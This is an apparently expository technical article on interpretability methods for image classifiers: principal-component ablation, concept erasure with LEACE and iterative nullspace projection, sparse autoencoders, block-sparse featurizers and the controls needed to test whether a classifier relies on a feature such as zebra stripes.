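Photographs of horses at jumping events often contain striped hurdles, so a classifier may use hurdles to recognise horses. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues pointed out in *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) that suppressing the "hurdle" direction in a horse detector also affects "stripes" and could make it harder to tell zebras from horses. This example is an illustration, and their measurements come from artificial birds and photographs of skin lesions.

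If stripes lie along (1, 0) and hurdles along (0.6, 0.8), the two directions overlap, so removing the hurdle direction also shortens a stripe vector from length 1 to 0.8. An ablation meant to remove only hurdles therefore removes 36% of the stripe vector's squared length.

Bareeva and colleagues use a form of mean ablation in which the average comes from images without the unwanted feature, or artefact:

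a′ = a − (v · (a − μ_without))v

Images without the artefact also varied substantially along v, so v carries more than the artefact, and removing it changes those images too. In one experiment, researchers put a green box into some pictures of one bird species and labelled those pictures as a second species. Ordinary pictures of the second species also scored high on the "green box" direction, although they contained no box.

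The table gives a ResNet18's accuracy on test images without the artefacts.

| Artefacts | No suppression | Always suppressed | Suppressed only when detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green box, two bird classes | 98.8% | 40.1% | 97.6% |
| Ten background objects, ten bird classes | 93.3% | 3.6% | 92.6% |
| Plasters, skin markers and reflections, skin lesions | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% |

The large drops in the third column suggest entanglement, because these images contain nothing that the removal was meant to target. General damage could also cause these drops, so matched controls are still necessary.

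Constant suppression apparently made the network predict the first species for every image. Its accuracy rose from 12.1% to 100% on images with the green box, where that answer was correct. On images without the box, its F1 score averaged over both species was 28.6%. A network with 40.1% accuracy gets exactly this score if it gives every image the same label. In another network, VGG16, the scores are consistent with predicting the second species for every image.

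Bareeva and colleagues respond by suppressing the direction only when a separate detector finds the artefact, optionally combined with a condition on the predicted class. This protects most images without the artefact, as the last column shows, and the ResNet18 still classified 97% of the images with a green box correctly. The method depends on the detector being right, and it can still damage valid features in images that contain the artefact. For example, when every skin photograph had an added reflection, it lowered the ResNet18's accuracy from 50.1% to 46.2%.

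Conditional suppression is therefore more useful for repairing a classifier than for testing what it relies on. It leaves the directions entangled and skips the images where removal would make the entanglement easiest to see. A test of reliance should include those images.

### Number and proportion in pictures of dots

*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these precautions in a study of how networks represent number. The researchers showed networks pictures of up to 30 black and white dots to test whether reading the number of dots from the activations depends on the directions that represent the proportion of white dots.

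To find the proportion directions, they averaged the activations over pictures with different numbers of dots and ran PCA on the averages. They trained a linear decoder to read the number from intact activations, then removed the proportion subspace V:

a′ = a − VVᵀ(a − μ)

The decoder wasn't retrained, so the increase in its error measures how much it relied on the removed directions. A new decoder might have recovered the number from the remaining directions. In an ordinary ablation, the classifier's later layers take the place of the fixed decoder.

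Keeping the mean matters here because the number and proportion directions aren't at right angles. Deleting the proportion coordinates completely would also shift every vector along the number direction, beyond the usual range. The decoder could then make errors even if it doesn't normally use proportion.

Cho and colleagues also checked whether the decoder worked before the removal. Always guessing the median number of dots gives an average error of 7.48.

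| Network | Error before removal | Increase after removing proportion |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, untrained | 1.85 | 3.22 |
| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet | 1.27 | 1.97 |
| EfficientNet-B0, untrained | 9.36 | 0.00 |
| EfficientNet-B0, trained on ImageNet | 1.39 | 0.85 |

The untrained EfficientNet-B0 appears completely unaffected, but its decoder was already worse than a constant guess and had nothing to lose.

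The control was to remove random subspaces with as many dimensions as the proportion subspace. It shows that losing just any two dimensions doesn't cause the drop, but it doesn't match the amount of variance removed. The AlexNet layer has 43,264 dimensions, so two random ones carry about 0.005% of the variance on average, and the proportion subspace probably carries far more. A better control would remove other leading directions with the same total variance.

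Stronger evidence comes from changing the angle between the number and proportion subspaces in 12 trained networks. Widening the angle reduced the damage from the removal, and narrowing it increased the damage. Neither change had much effect on the decoders' accuracy before the removal. A control that matches only the number of dimensions couldn't show this dependence on the angle.

### A minimum set of controls

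For the claim that a classifier needs stripes to recognise zebras, a reasonable minimum is:

1. **A working baseline.** Before the removal, the classifier should do clearly better on the test images than a constant guess. Afterwards, count the predicted labels for all classes, in case the network now gives nearly every image the same one.
2. **Matched directions.** Remove at least 19 other directions with about the same variance, at right angles to the stripe component. Use the same images and the same removal method, and report the whole range of results.
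3. **A second replacement value.** Repeat the test with stripe scores from real plain animals. If the drop depends heavily on the replacement, limit the later neurons to their natural ranges and see whether the drop disappears.
4. **Other classes without the feature.** Check accuracy on plain animals such as horses and camels, which shouldn't need a stripe component to provide evidence of stripes. Their logits can still change if the absence of stripes was evidence for them, so the replacement score should come from plain animals here too.
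5. **Zebras without visible stripes.** These could be zebras covered in mud, or edited photographs alongside copies that the same editor redrew with stripes. The classifier must recognise at least some of them before the removal.

The replacement value matters most for the stripeless zebras. Suppose their average stripe score at the penultimate layer is −0.8 and the zebra logit has a weight of 3 on the component. Ordinary mean ablation sets their scores to 0, which raises their zebra logits by an average of 2.4, as if they had faint stripes. Setting the scores to −0.8 instead leaves their average zebra logit unchanged and lowers the logit of a striped zebra with a score of 1 by 5.4. If accuracy then falls as much on the stripeless zebras as on the striped ones, the loss of stripes can't explain the drop.

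## When the prediction survives the removal

Sometimes the opposite happens. The experimenter removes the stripe component from a zebra's activations, and the classifier still predicts "zebra" with almost the same logit. There are three possible explanations:

- The network never used the stripes.
- The network has the stripes elsewhere too, so the later layers can do without this copy.
- The removal was incomplete, and the edited activation vector still contains the stripes along other directions.

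Of the three explanations, only "never used" would mean that the classifier doesn't rely on stripes. A null result fits all three equally well, so the experimenter needs further tests. At the penultimate layer, the experimenter also needs to rule out a trivial case, since removing a direction in the null space of the final map can't change any logit.

### What one removal leaves behind

Label each image +1 if the animal is striped and −1 if it is plain, with equal numbers of both. Let c be the list of covariances between this label and each neuron. With these labels, c is half the difference between the average striped vector and the average plain one. Mean ablation along a direction v changes it to

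c′ = c − (v · c)v

which is zero only if c is parallel to v.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if and only if this covariance is zero, or equivalently if both groups have the same average activation vector. The proof covers probes trained with any convex loss, which includes the usual ones. The idea is that a linear probe's average output for a group depends only on the group's average vector, so if those vectors are equal, the probe's average output is the same for both groups.

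Suppose a layer has two principal components as its axes and its covariance vector is c = (0.8, 0.6). Removing the first component leaves (0, 0.6), and removing the second leaves (0.8, 0). Even removing a direction close to c doesn't erase the stripes. The direction (0.6, 0.8) is only 16 degrees from c, but removing it leaves a covariance vector 28% as long as the original.

The variances also affect how well a probe can detect stripes after a component is removed. Suppose the first component has variance 4, the second has variance 0.5, and both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance. Before any removal, a linear probe identifies striped animals with 99.7% accuracy. Removing the first component takes away 89% of the variance, but a new probe still reaches 95%. Removing the second component instead lowers accuracy to 67%, even though it holds only 11% of the variance.

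Removing a principal component erases all linear information about its own score. The covariance between the activations and the score is Cv = λv, which is parallel to v, so removing v leaves zero covariance. This is true of every principal component, whatever it represents, so failing to recover the score from the ablated activations confirms only that the code works. The score is also only a stand-in for the stripes. In the example, the first component's score has a correlation of just 0.4 with the stripe label.

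The one exception is when the experimenter divides the images into striped and plain animals. The single between-class component is then parallel to c, so removing it erases all linear information about the label.

### Iterative and closed-form erasure

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced a way to remove a feature without knowing in advance how many directions encode it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues train a linear probe to detect the feature, remove the direction of the probe's weights from the representations, and repeat until new probes can't detect the feature. They found that one removal usually isn't enough, because several directions can each partly capture the feature.

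This is partly because a probe's weights don't usually point along c. In the two-component example, the best probe has the direction (0.16, 0.99). Removing that direction leaves some covariance, and a new probe is still 65% accurate.

Removing one well-chosen direction is enough for a feature with two values. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) removed gender from word representations with a single projection along the difference between the group averages. Linear probes then predicted gender about as poorly as they did after 35 rounds of iterative removal, and the similarities between other words changed less.

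Belrose and colleagues found the smallest edit that works. For a feature with two values, their formula becomes

a′ = a − c × [cᵀC⁻¹(a − μ)] / [cᵀC⁻¹c]

The fraction uses all the neurons together to estimate how much of the pattern c the activation vector contains, and the formula subtracts that much of c. Among all edits that apply a linear map, add a constant and bring the covariance to zero, this one moves the activations the least on average. The method is called LEACE, for least-squares concept erasure.

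| Removal in the two-component example | Average squared distance moved | Accuracy of a new linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 4.00 | 95% |
| Second principal component | 0.50 | 67% |
| Direction of the probe's weights | 0.59 | 65% |
| Direction of c | 2.74 | 50% |
| LEACE | 1.14 | 50% |

The two methods can lead to different conclusions about a network. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the language model BERT, one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of iterative removal took out 360 dimensions, yet a probe could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, the most that 18 categories can require, just as ten classes have at most nine between-class components. Iterative removal harmed BERT's predictions most at layer 6, while LEACE harmed them most at layer 11. The effect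 at layer 6 is hard to attribute to parts of speech because iterative removal took out hundreds of dimensions. Iterative removal can therefore mislead by leaving the feature in place if it stops early, or by damaging the network if it continues.

### Where a network reads a feature and where it writes it

Why don't a probe's weights point along c? Consider a layer with two neurons. One contains stripes plus brightness, and the other contains only brightness:

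a = (S + B, B)

Adding stripes to the image changes only the first neuron, so the network writes stripes along (1, 0). But the best way to read them is to subtract the second neuron from the first, which cancels the brightness. The reading direction is therefore (1, −1), at 45 degrees to the writing direction. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) calls the writing direction the encoding direction and the reading direction the decoding direction.

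If S and B are independent with variance 1, removing the reading direction leaves a vector whose only varying coordinate is (S + 2B)/√2. A fifth of its variance still comes from stripes. Removing the writing direction leaves (0, B), so the first neuron loses its brightness along with the stripes. LEACE reads along (1, −1) and subtracts along (1, 0), so it leaves (B, B) and removes only the stripes.

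Mean ablation of a principal component measures and changes the activations along the same direction, which is the best choice only in special cases. For example, *MidSteer* (2026) proves that projecting out the difference between group averages is the same as LEACE if the activations have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) tested the distinction on image classifiers. They made pairs of images with and without a feature by inserting timestamps into photographs of skin lesions, brightening X-rays of hands, and generating cartoon birds with interchangeable parts. The difference between the activations in each pair showed the true writing direction. In every convolutional layer of VGG16, the covariance between activations and label matched that direction better than a probe's weights did, although the probe more accurately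 separated images with the feature from those without it.

The choice of direction also affected attempts to repair the classifiers. The VGG16 trained on skin lesions had learned to use the timestamp, and its accuracy was 28% when every test image had one. Pahde and colleagues retrained it with a penalty for sensitivity to the timestamp direction. Accuracy rose to 69% with the covariance direction, but to at most 37% with any of four kinds of probe. The advantage was much smaller in three other networks, where the covariance direction gave 71–73% and the best probe 67–72%.

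Because c also picks up anything that tends to accompany stripes, such as dry grass, the experimenter should balance the backgrounds before calculating it.

### The number of removals is not a property of the feature

If iterative removal takes 30 rounds, that doesn't necessarily mean the network spreads the feature over 30 dimensions. Jin, Dong and colleagues proved this in August 2026 in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*.

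Jin and colleagues' proof uses the same kind of layer as the example above. If the neurons contain (S, B), the reading and writing directions coincide, and one removal erases the stripes. If they contain (S + B, B), it takes two removals, because the first leaves some stripes behind. The two layers contain the same information, and the next layer could compute the same outputs from either one with different weights. In both cases, stripes are a single quantity that one well-chosen edit can erase. The proof shows that any mixing, however slight, raises the number of removals needed to erase the stripes completely from one to two.

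The difference can be larger with more neurons. In an eight-dimensional example with a two-dimensional feature, the count was two in the original coordinates and eight in all 200 stretched versions. Measuring angles with the covariance matrix, as LEACE does, gave a count of two every time.

They also tested a trained video network, V-JEPA2, on whether a hand is touching an object. In the original coordinates, after ten removals, a probe had a 0.60 chance of ranking a random touching image above a random non-touching one, compared with 0.50 for guessing. When they stretched the coordinates and standardised them again, the chance after ten removals was 0.79. Principal components also change when the neurons are rescaled, so the number of components removed before the "zebra" prediction disappears is no better as a measure of how widely the network distributes information about stripes.

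Too few images can also make a feature seem spread out. Jin and colleagues generated data with 1,024 dimensions in which a single known direction determined the label. When they estimated that direction from 100 examples and removed it, a new probe still scored 0.88, compared with 0.57 when they used 8,000 examples. The leftover information came from errors in the estimate. The new probe must also be trained on separate images, because a probe trained on the images used to choose what to remove can score exactly 0.50 automatically.

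### Shapes and patterns that probes could no longer detect

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, ran a controlled experiment on predictions that survive removal. They generated 18 image classes by combining three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and two strokes (clean or fuzzy). A "dax", for example, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. Linear classifiers trained on activations from five image networks named the class with about 98% accuracy.

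They then used one round of iterative removal to take out layout, shape or stroke. Probes for the removed property fell to near chance, while probes for the other two mostly kept working. All five networks, however, stayed far above chance on the removed property. If they had relied on the same information as the probes, removing layout should have left them able to recognise shape and stroke but forced them to guess layout, with one chance in three of being right. Further rounds of removal damaged all three properties.

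One explanation Lovering and Pavlick consider is that the networks represent "dax" as a unit, separately from "horizontal" and "oval", and that the classifier uses only that representation. They also point out that the removal may have failed. This is plausible because three layouts have three average vectors, and removing one direction can't make them equal unless they lie on a line. Removing the direction a probe uses will also tend to make similar probes fail, even if a classifier with different weights can still find the property.

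A follow-up project, *Testing Concept Ablation Algorithms*, used the same images and a CLIP network. As before, removing one direction lowered the accuracy of the probes but not of the classifier. The project then tested a method that trains the removal and a probe against each other. When this method removed several directions, both accuracies fell. The write-up attributes the earlier failure to redundant copies, but incomplete removal explains it just as well, since a more thorough edit at the same layer was enough to change the classification.

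### Selective neurons that the network can lose

Removing whole groups of neurons can give a similar result. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) sorted the neurons in each layer of four ImageNet classifiers into 16 equal groups by selectivity (how much more active a neuron is for one class than for others) and average activity. For each group, they trained a probe to recognise the class, then set the group to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

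Probes worked best on neurons that were much more or much less active for the class than for other classes. But removing most groups of these neurons had little effect on the prediction. The correct class fell furthest in the ranking when the group removed was both the most selective and the most active. For bookcases, removing that group from one layer of AlexNet lowered the correct class by nearly 300 places.

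This is good evidence that high probe accuracy doesn't predict the effect of a removal, but it doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the other selective neurons. A neuron that is active for everything except bookcases is very informative to a probe, but its activation is already close to zero in a photograph of a bookcase, so setting it to zero changes almost nothing. Replacing its activation with the average over all classes would be a fairer test, because that would remove the information in its low activation.

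### What can survive a complete linear erasure

Even an edit that brings the covariance exactly to zero can leave the feature available to later layers. Suppose that after the edit, nine out of ten striped animals have the value 1 along some direction, the tenth has −9, and all plain animals have 0. Both groups average zero, so a probe trained in the usual way learns nothing. But a later neuron that activates only above 0.5 would still classify 95% of the animals correctly if the groups are equally large. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly notes that a linear score can rank two groups better than chance even when their averages are equal.

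The paper also distinguishes between erasing a feature over all images and erasing it within each class. For example, a rider might raise a coordinate by 1 in photographs of horses and lower it by 1 in photographs of camels. With equal numbers of both animals, the overall covariance between the coordinate and the rider's presence is zero, but a later layer that can distinguish horses from camels could still use the coordinate to detect the rider.

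The network can also recover the feature from outside the edited activations. If the experimenter edits one position in the grid, other positions may still carry information about the stripes, and some networks have connections that skip layers and can bypass the edit. Later layers may also compute the feature again from whatever remains. To prevent this, Belrose and colleagues erase at every layer in sequence. They calculate the edit for one layer, apply it, run the edited activations through the next layer, and calculate the next edit from the result. Calculating all the edits from the intact network could fail, because each edit changes the activations that later layers produce.

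They did this with parts of speech in seven language models. For LLaMA-7B, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random subspaces with the same number of dimensions had no effect. An older method that also brings the covariance to zero, but ignores correlations between neurons, raised the error to 3.24. Since both methods erase the same linear information, much of the larger increase probably came from damage to other features, which is a reason to use the smallest edit and matched controls.

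### Red on a known axis

In an ordinary network, nobody knows for certain where a feature is, which makes it hard to check whether a removal worked. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, avoid this by choosing the location before training. Their network compresses a colour's red, green and blue values into a unit-length vector of four or five numbers, then reconstructs the colour. During training, they pull examples labelled "red" towards the first axis, using about 83 labels in a run of 96,064 examples.

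They then removed the axis in two ways. The table shows how much the reconstruction error increased from zero.

| Network | Removal | Red | Cyan | Lime and purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red pulled towards the axis | Project it out of the activations | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Red pulled towards the axis | Set its weights to zero | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| All other colours also pushed off the axis | Project it out of the activations | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
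| All other colours also pushed off the axis | Set its weights to zero | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The test is useful because Fraser and Wielopolski could calculate the error to expect if the information about red were gone. The error is 0.25 if the network falls back on medium grey, and 0.33 on average if it produces a random colour. The results are close to these values, so the network apparently had no second usable copy of red, although pulling red towards an axis doesn't by itself prevent one.

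The damage to cyan shows that a feature's known location can also hold other features. Nothing had kept cyan off the red axis in the first network, so setting the weights to zero removed both colours. Pushing other colours away from that axis during training fixed this.

These results come from tiny networks, and for each design the researchers chose the most selective of the best models from 60 training runs. Zeroing the weights was also less consistent across runs than projection. But the same approach could provide a positive control for classifiers. An experimenter could train a network to represent stripes along a known axis, then check that the usual procedure for finding and removing a stripe component changes its predictions. If it doesn't, a null result from an ordinary classifier is only weak evidence that the classifier doesn't rely on stripes.

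### Telling the three explanations apart

For a zebra classifier, the following steps distinguish between the explanations. At each step, the experimenter should record the zebra logit minus the horse logit as well as the predicted label.

1. **Edit the image.** Paint the zebras brown, and compare them with copies that the same editor redrew with stripes. If the margin stays the same, the classifier doesn't need stripes on these images. It might still use them when other evidence is missing, so repeat the comparison with the mane and head hidden before concluding that it never uses them.
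2. **Train a new probe.** If the brown zebras have a lower margin but the ablated ones don't, the removal has missed something. Train a stripe probe on ablated activations from one set of images and test it on another. If it beats chance, the removal was incomplete.
3. **Erase the stripes fully at the same layer.** Use LEACE with several thousand labelled images and balanced backgrounds, and check that a new probe fails on held-out images. If the margin now falls by more than it does in matched controls, the classifier was using stripes that the component didn't capture.
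4. **Erase them at every later layer too.** If the margin falls only now, the later layers were getting the stripes from somewhere else.

| Explanation | Margin for brown zebras | New probe after the original ablation | Margin after full erasure at one layer | Margin after erasure at all later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never used | unchanged | may find stripes | unchanged | unchanged |
| Present elsewhere too | falls | finds nothing | unchanged | falls |
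| Incomplete removal | falls | finds stripes | falls | falls |

Two explanations can apply at once. If the probe finds stripes but full erasure at one layer doesn't lower the margin, the original removal was incomplete and the network also represents the stripes elsewhere. If the margin is lower for the brown zebras but no erasure changes it, the later layers may be using the stripe information non-linearly. A non-linear probe, trained separately for each class, could show whether that information remains after erasure.

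## Principal components against other ways of splitting activations

If removing a principal component doesn't change a prediction, the component may have been the wrong part to remove. An experimenter could instead remove single neurons, features from a learned dictionary, subspaces of several dimensions, or channels chosen for their effect on the output. Some of these isolate a visual feature better than principal components do, but most take more work, and a changed prediction means something slightly different depending on what was removed.

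### Components and single neurons in AlexNet

Single neurons are the simplest option because they need no decomposition. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares them with principal components in every layer of AlexNet. Accounting for 80% of the variance in fc1, the first fully connected layer, takes 42 components or 2,782 of the layer's 4,096 neurons.

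PCA guarantees the direction of this result, since no 42 neurons can have more variance than the first 42 components, but the size of the gap is informative. If the neurons varied independently, the components would be the neurons themselves and there would be no gap. The large gap means that the neurons in fc1 vary together a great deal, so each one alone shows only a small part of the layer's activity.

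Dey and colleagues then removed more and more directions, starting with those of highest variance, and measured accuracy on ImageNet. In most layers, removing components lowered accuracy faster than removing the same number of neurons. But the comparison doesn't match the variance removed, so removing components might lower accuracy more just because they carry more variance. Plotting accuracy against the variance removed, instead of the number of directions, would be a fairer test. The result is still useful in practice, because someone with time to inspect only a few dozen directions will cover much more of the layer with components than with neurons.

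For the user study, the researchers chose points along each component or neuron and found the image patches whose activations were closest to each point. The 22 participants saw the resulting series twice, once in order and once shuffled, and picked the version that changed coherently from left to right. Guessing would be right half the time. On average, participants did better with components than with neurons in every layer, especially conv2, fc1 and fc2.

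This test may favour components because moving along a direction with little variance hardly changes the target point, so the closest patches differ mostly in other ways. A neuron's series could then look random even if the neuron responds to something recognisable. Spotting the ordered series is also easier than naming what changes in it. Dey and colleagues limit their recommendation to "networks like AlexNet".

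Individual neurons can match visual concepts better than random directions do. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) counts the distinct visual concepts that match individual units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The count was 80% lower after a random rotation of the axes, which keeps all the information but replaces every neuron with a mixture of neurons. Principal components are also mixtures, but not random ones, so they may match more concepts than the randomly rotated axes did.

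*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) is more critical of PCA. It proves that the leading components best preserve the network's predictions if the remaining layers preserve the distances between activation vectors and the network gives every image exactly the right output. These conditions are strict, and without them the directions that best reconstruct the activations need not best preserve the predictions. The paper also calls the components' lack of interpretability a major bottleneck. This is compatible with the user study, which found only that components were easier to interpret than neurons.

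### A direction for police vans and dogs

Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, start from directions much like principal components and then correct two of their weaknesses. They apply singular value decomposition to the activations of Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier. This gives the principal components if the activations have mean zero, but their formulas don't subtract the mean, so the leading direction may partly describe the average image.

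The first correction is to the ranking. For each image, they multiply the score along a direction by the slope of the class output along it. They average this product over the images of the class to get g, and compare it with the average for all other classes:

importance = (g − g_other) / σ_other

Here σ_other is the standard deviation of the product over the other classes. A direction with high variance but no effect on the class therefore ranks lower.

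The top direction for "zebra" responded to stripes, including the black and white lines of text on a restaurant menu. The top direction for "police van" responded to tyres, police graphics and the chests of dogs. Removing it could therefore also damage dog predictions, and a drop in "police van" predictions wouldn't show which of these features mattered.

The second correction is to split such mixtures. Graziani and colleagues take the images with the highest scores along a direction, group them by similarity, and use the average activation vector of each group as a new direction. This separated the police graphics from the dog fur, and split another direction into babies, teddy bears and necklaces. The new directions are no longer at right angles to each other, so removing one can remove part of another.

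In the layer they examined most closely, most singular vectors produced only one group, while many neurons produced at least two. This is better evidence for components than the variance comparison in AlexNet, because PCA doesn't guarantee this result. People could also recognise what the image segments for each final direction had in common. Thirty participants picked the odd one out of five segments correctly 88% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

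To test how concepts affect predictions, the researchers set weights to zero wherever a concept's vector had large entries, which for "lionfish" meant 204 of 2,048 weights. Removing five concepts lowered accuracy on 1,000 validation images from 76.2% to 67.6%, while zeroing random weights lowered it to 73.4%. The concepts matter more than random weights, but about a third of the drop also occurs in the control. The method also deletes whole neurons instead of one direction, so it removes whatever else those neurons represent. The random weights may also belong to less active neurons, and ruling that out would require a control matched for activity.

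### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder never requires its directions to be at right angles, the rule that may explain why PCA missed edge angle in the filter test by Dey and colleagues. With dictionary directions d_1, …, d_m, its approximation of an activation vector is

a ≈ b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_m d_m

An encoder calculates the strengths f_i, and most of them are zero for any one image. A common way to achieve this is to train the dictionary and encoder to minimise

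(squared rebuilding error) + β × (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_m)

where a larger β means fewer active features. In PCA, nearly every image has a nonzero score on every component, so removing one component changes nearly every image. A stripe feature in a sparse autoencoder should have a strength of zero for a boat, and removing it would then leave the boat's activations alone.

In the earlier example of mixed components, stripes lie along (1, 0) and grass along (0.6, 0.8). An image with one unit of each has the activation vector (1.6, 0.8). This vector lies along the first principal component, so mean ablation reduces it to zero and removes both features. If a sparse autoencoder has learned the two true directions, the experimenter can subtract (1, 0) and leave the grass feature, (0.6, 0.8), intact.

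The dictionary may not contain those directions. In their survey, Barez and colleagues list known problems including duplicated features, features that split into several others, and features that change with the random seed. If a dictionary has five stripe features, removing one may do very little, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't need stripes. This may partly explain why suppressing single features changed no labels in Sharma's aircraft classifier.

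The rebuilt vector is also only approximate, and the error could lower accuracy by itself. It is therefore safer to subtract f_i d_i from the original activations than to run the network on the rebuilt ones.

PCA has neither problem. It has an exact solution, so the same activations always give the same components, apart from their signs and ties in variance. Barez and colleagues describe it as fast, stable and scalable. They object that it ranks directions by variance over the whole dataset, while much interesting information matters only in some contexts. For example, the presence of a bridle might vary a lot among horses, but hardly at all in a collection that also includes boats and buildings.

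Independent component analysis also allows directions that aren't at right angles. According to the same survey, early studies found it no more interpretable than sparse autoencoders, but in 2026 a newer version performed about as well as sparse autoencoders.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some features need more than one dimension. Suppose a layer represents the direction of a curve, θ, as the point (cos θ, sin θ). If all values of θ are equally common, both coordinates have a variance of 1/2, so PCA could return any two perpendicular axes in the plane. Mean-ablating the first coordinate makes curves at 30 and 150 degrees identical, since both become (0, 0.5), but a curve at 210 degrees becomes (0, −0.5) and remains distinct from them. To erase θ completely, the experimenter has to ablate both coordinates.

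Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, build this idea into the decomposition. Their block-sparse featurizers give each concept a block of several directions, with one coordinate for each. The rebuilt activation vector is a sum over a few active blocks:

a ≈ Σ_g (z_g1 d_g1 + z_g2 d_g2 + … + z_gb d_gb)

In the simplest version, an encoder computes all the coordinates and keeps only the k blocks with the longest coordinate vectors. An active block can use any combination of its directions. Rotating the axes inside a block changes its coordinates but not the reconstructed vector, so a single coordinate has no fixed meaning and it makes sense to remove the whole block.

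They first tested the method on artificial activations made by adding points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres. Three versions of the method recovered 93–97% of the variance of each shape, close to the 99% maximum. An ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%, because it spread each shape over several features. The artificial data match the method's assumptions, so the test mainly shows that the method works if those assumptions are right.

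Results from real networks give some support to the assumptions. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun examined 32,000 blocks learned from the image network DINOv3. Each block had 16 directions available but rarely used more than about four, and most concepts had two to four effective dimensions. Larger blocks always reconstruct the activations better, so they compared methods by description length, which also counts the bits needed to describe the code. All three versions of the block-sparse featurizer had shorter descriptions than methods based on single directions.

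They also re-examined InceptionV1's curve detectors, neurons that each respond to curves in one direction. A single block captured the full continuous range of directions, while the neurons and ordinary dictionary features each covered only part of it. The block also contained a second pattern that repeats every half-turn, which explains why some of these neurons respond equally to curves 180 degrees apart.

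Removing a block would test whether a classifier relies on a concept in any of its forms. Testing one form, such as upright rather than flat ears, means moving the activations within the block. Fel and colleagues moved activations this way in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, where different points in one block produced differently twisted pretzels. Position within a block can therefore affect a generator's images, but it might not affect a classifier's output.

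Someone already using PCA can get some of the same benefit with less work by removing a pair or a small group of components. But PCA keeps each plane at right angles to all the others, so two concepts whose planes overlap would still mix.

### Decomposing effects instead of activations

All these methods split up what a layer contains, including parts that later layers never use. Melander and colleagues instead decompose each channel's contribution to the output. In one form of the calculation, the contribution of neuron j to a logit z is

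C_j = (h_j − h_j′) × (average slope of z with respect to h_j on the way from h′ to h)

where h is the layer's activation vector for the image and h′ is a baseline, such as all zeros. The contributions add up to the change in the logit between the two. With a baseline of zero, a neuron with an activation of 5 and an average slope of 0 contributes nothing, while one with an activation of 1 and an average slope of −2 lowers the logit by 2.

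They sum each channel's contributions over all positions and train a sparse autoencoder on the positive sums. Each learned feature, which they call a mode, is a group of channels that tend to raise the top logit together. To ablate a mode, they remove its most heavily weighted channels.

Removing channels chosen by contribution damages the target class more selectively than removing channels chosen by activation. The chosen channels were also sufficient to recognise the class in one test. When the researchers kept only the channels selected for "black widow", the network could still recognise black widows but not other classes. Contributions have an advantage partly by construction, because they are calculated from the same logits that decide the prediction. But a slope only estimates the effect of a large removal, and the ablations confirm that the estimate is useful.

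In the deeper half of a vision transformer, removing channels chosen by activation hurt other classes more than the target class. The features most active for a class apparently did not produce its prediction, and some may even have counted against it. Removing channels chosen by contribution hurt the target class more than other classes, but the effect was weaker than in the ResNet-50.

For comparing related classes such as zebra and horse, the difference between their logits would be a better target than the zebra logit alone, because contributions to the zebra logit miss any effect on the horse logit. Melander and colleagues also tried a contrastive target, and their autoencoders reconstructed those contributions with an R² above 0.85 in the four layers they analysed.

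Calculating the contributions for 50,000 images and all 16 blocks of a ResNet-50 took 4.1 hours on one graphics processor, and a faster approximation took 1.3 hours. Training the autoencoder then took three to seven minutes per layer. Different random seeds gave nearly identical results when the researchers grouped the modes by class, though small dictionaries were less stable in later layers.

### The 1994 version

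At the penultimate layer, with a baseline of zero, a neuron's contribution is its activation times the class's weight for it. Neuhaus and colleagues decompose these class-weighted activations to find bird feeders and graffiti. Dennis Sanger had already proposed analysing a network through products of activations and weights in 1989. Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane (1994), in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, applied PCA to such products in small networks.

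Their main question was whether to rescale the contributions to a variance of one before the decomposition, as many people do with PCA. Suppose a neuron has activation a, with mean ā and standard deviation σ, and an outgoing weight w. Its rescaled contribution is

(wa − wā) / (|w|σ) = ±(a − ā)/σ

The size of the weight cancels out, so a neuron that hardly affects the output counts as much as one that determines it. This removes the information that made contributions worth calculating.

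One of their networks classified points in a square by which pair of opposite quadrants they lay in. Without rescaling, the first component, with 44.3% of the variance, separated the two classes, but with rescaling only the third component did. On the harder task of telling two interlocking spirals apart, Shultz and colleagues had never found the distinction in their rescaled analyses. Without rescaling, the second and fourth components together separated all but 11.3% of the points.

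In the spiral network, the largest component accounted for 40.7% of the variance and followed the horizontal position of the point. So even when PCA takes the weights into account, the component with the most variance may not be the one that best separates the answers.

### Detecting and steering concepts in language models

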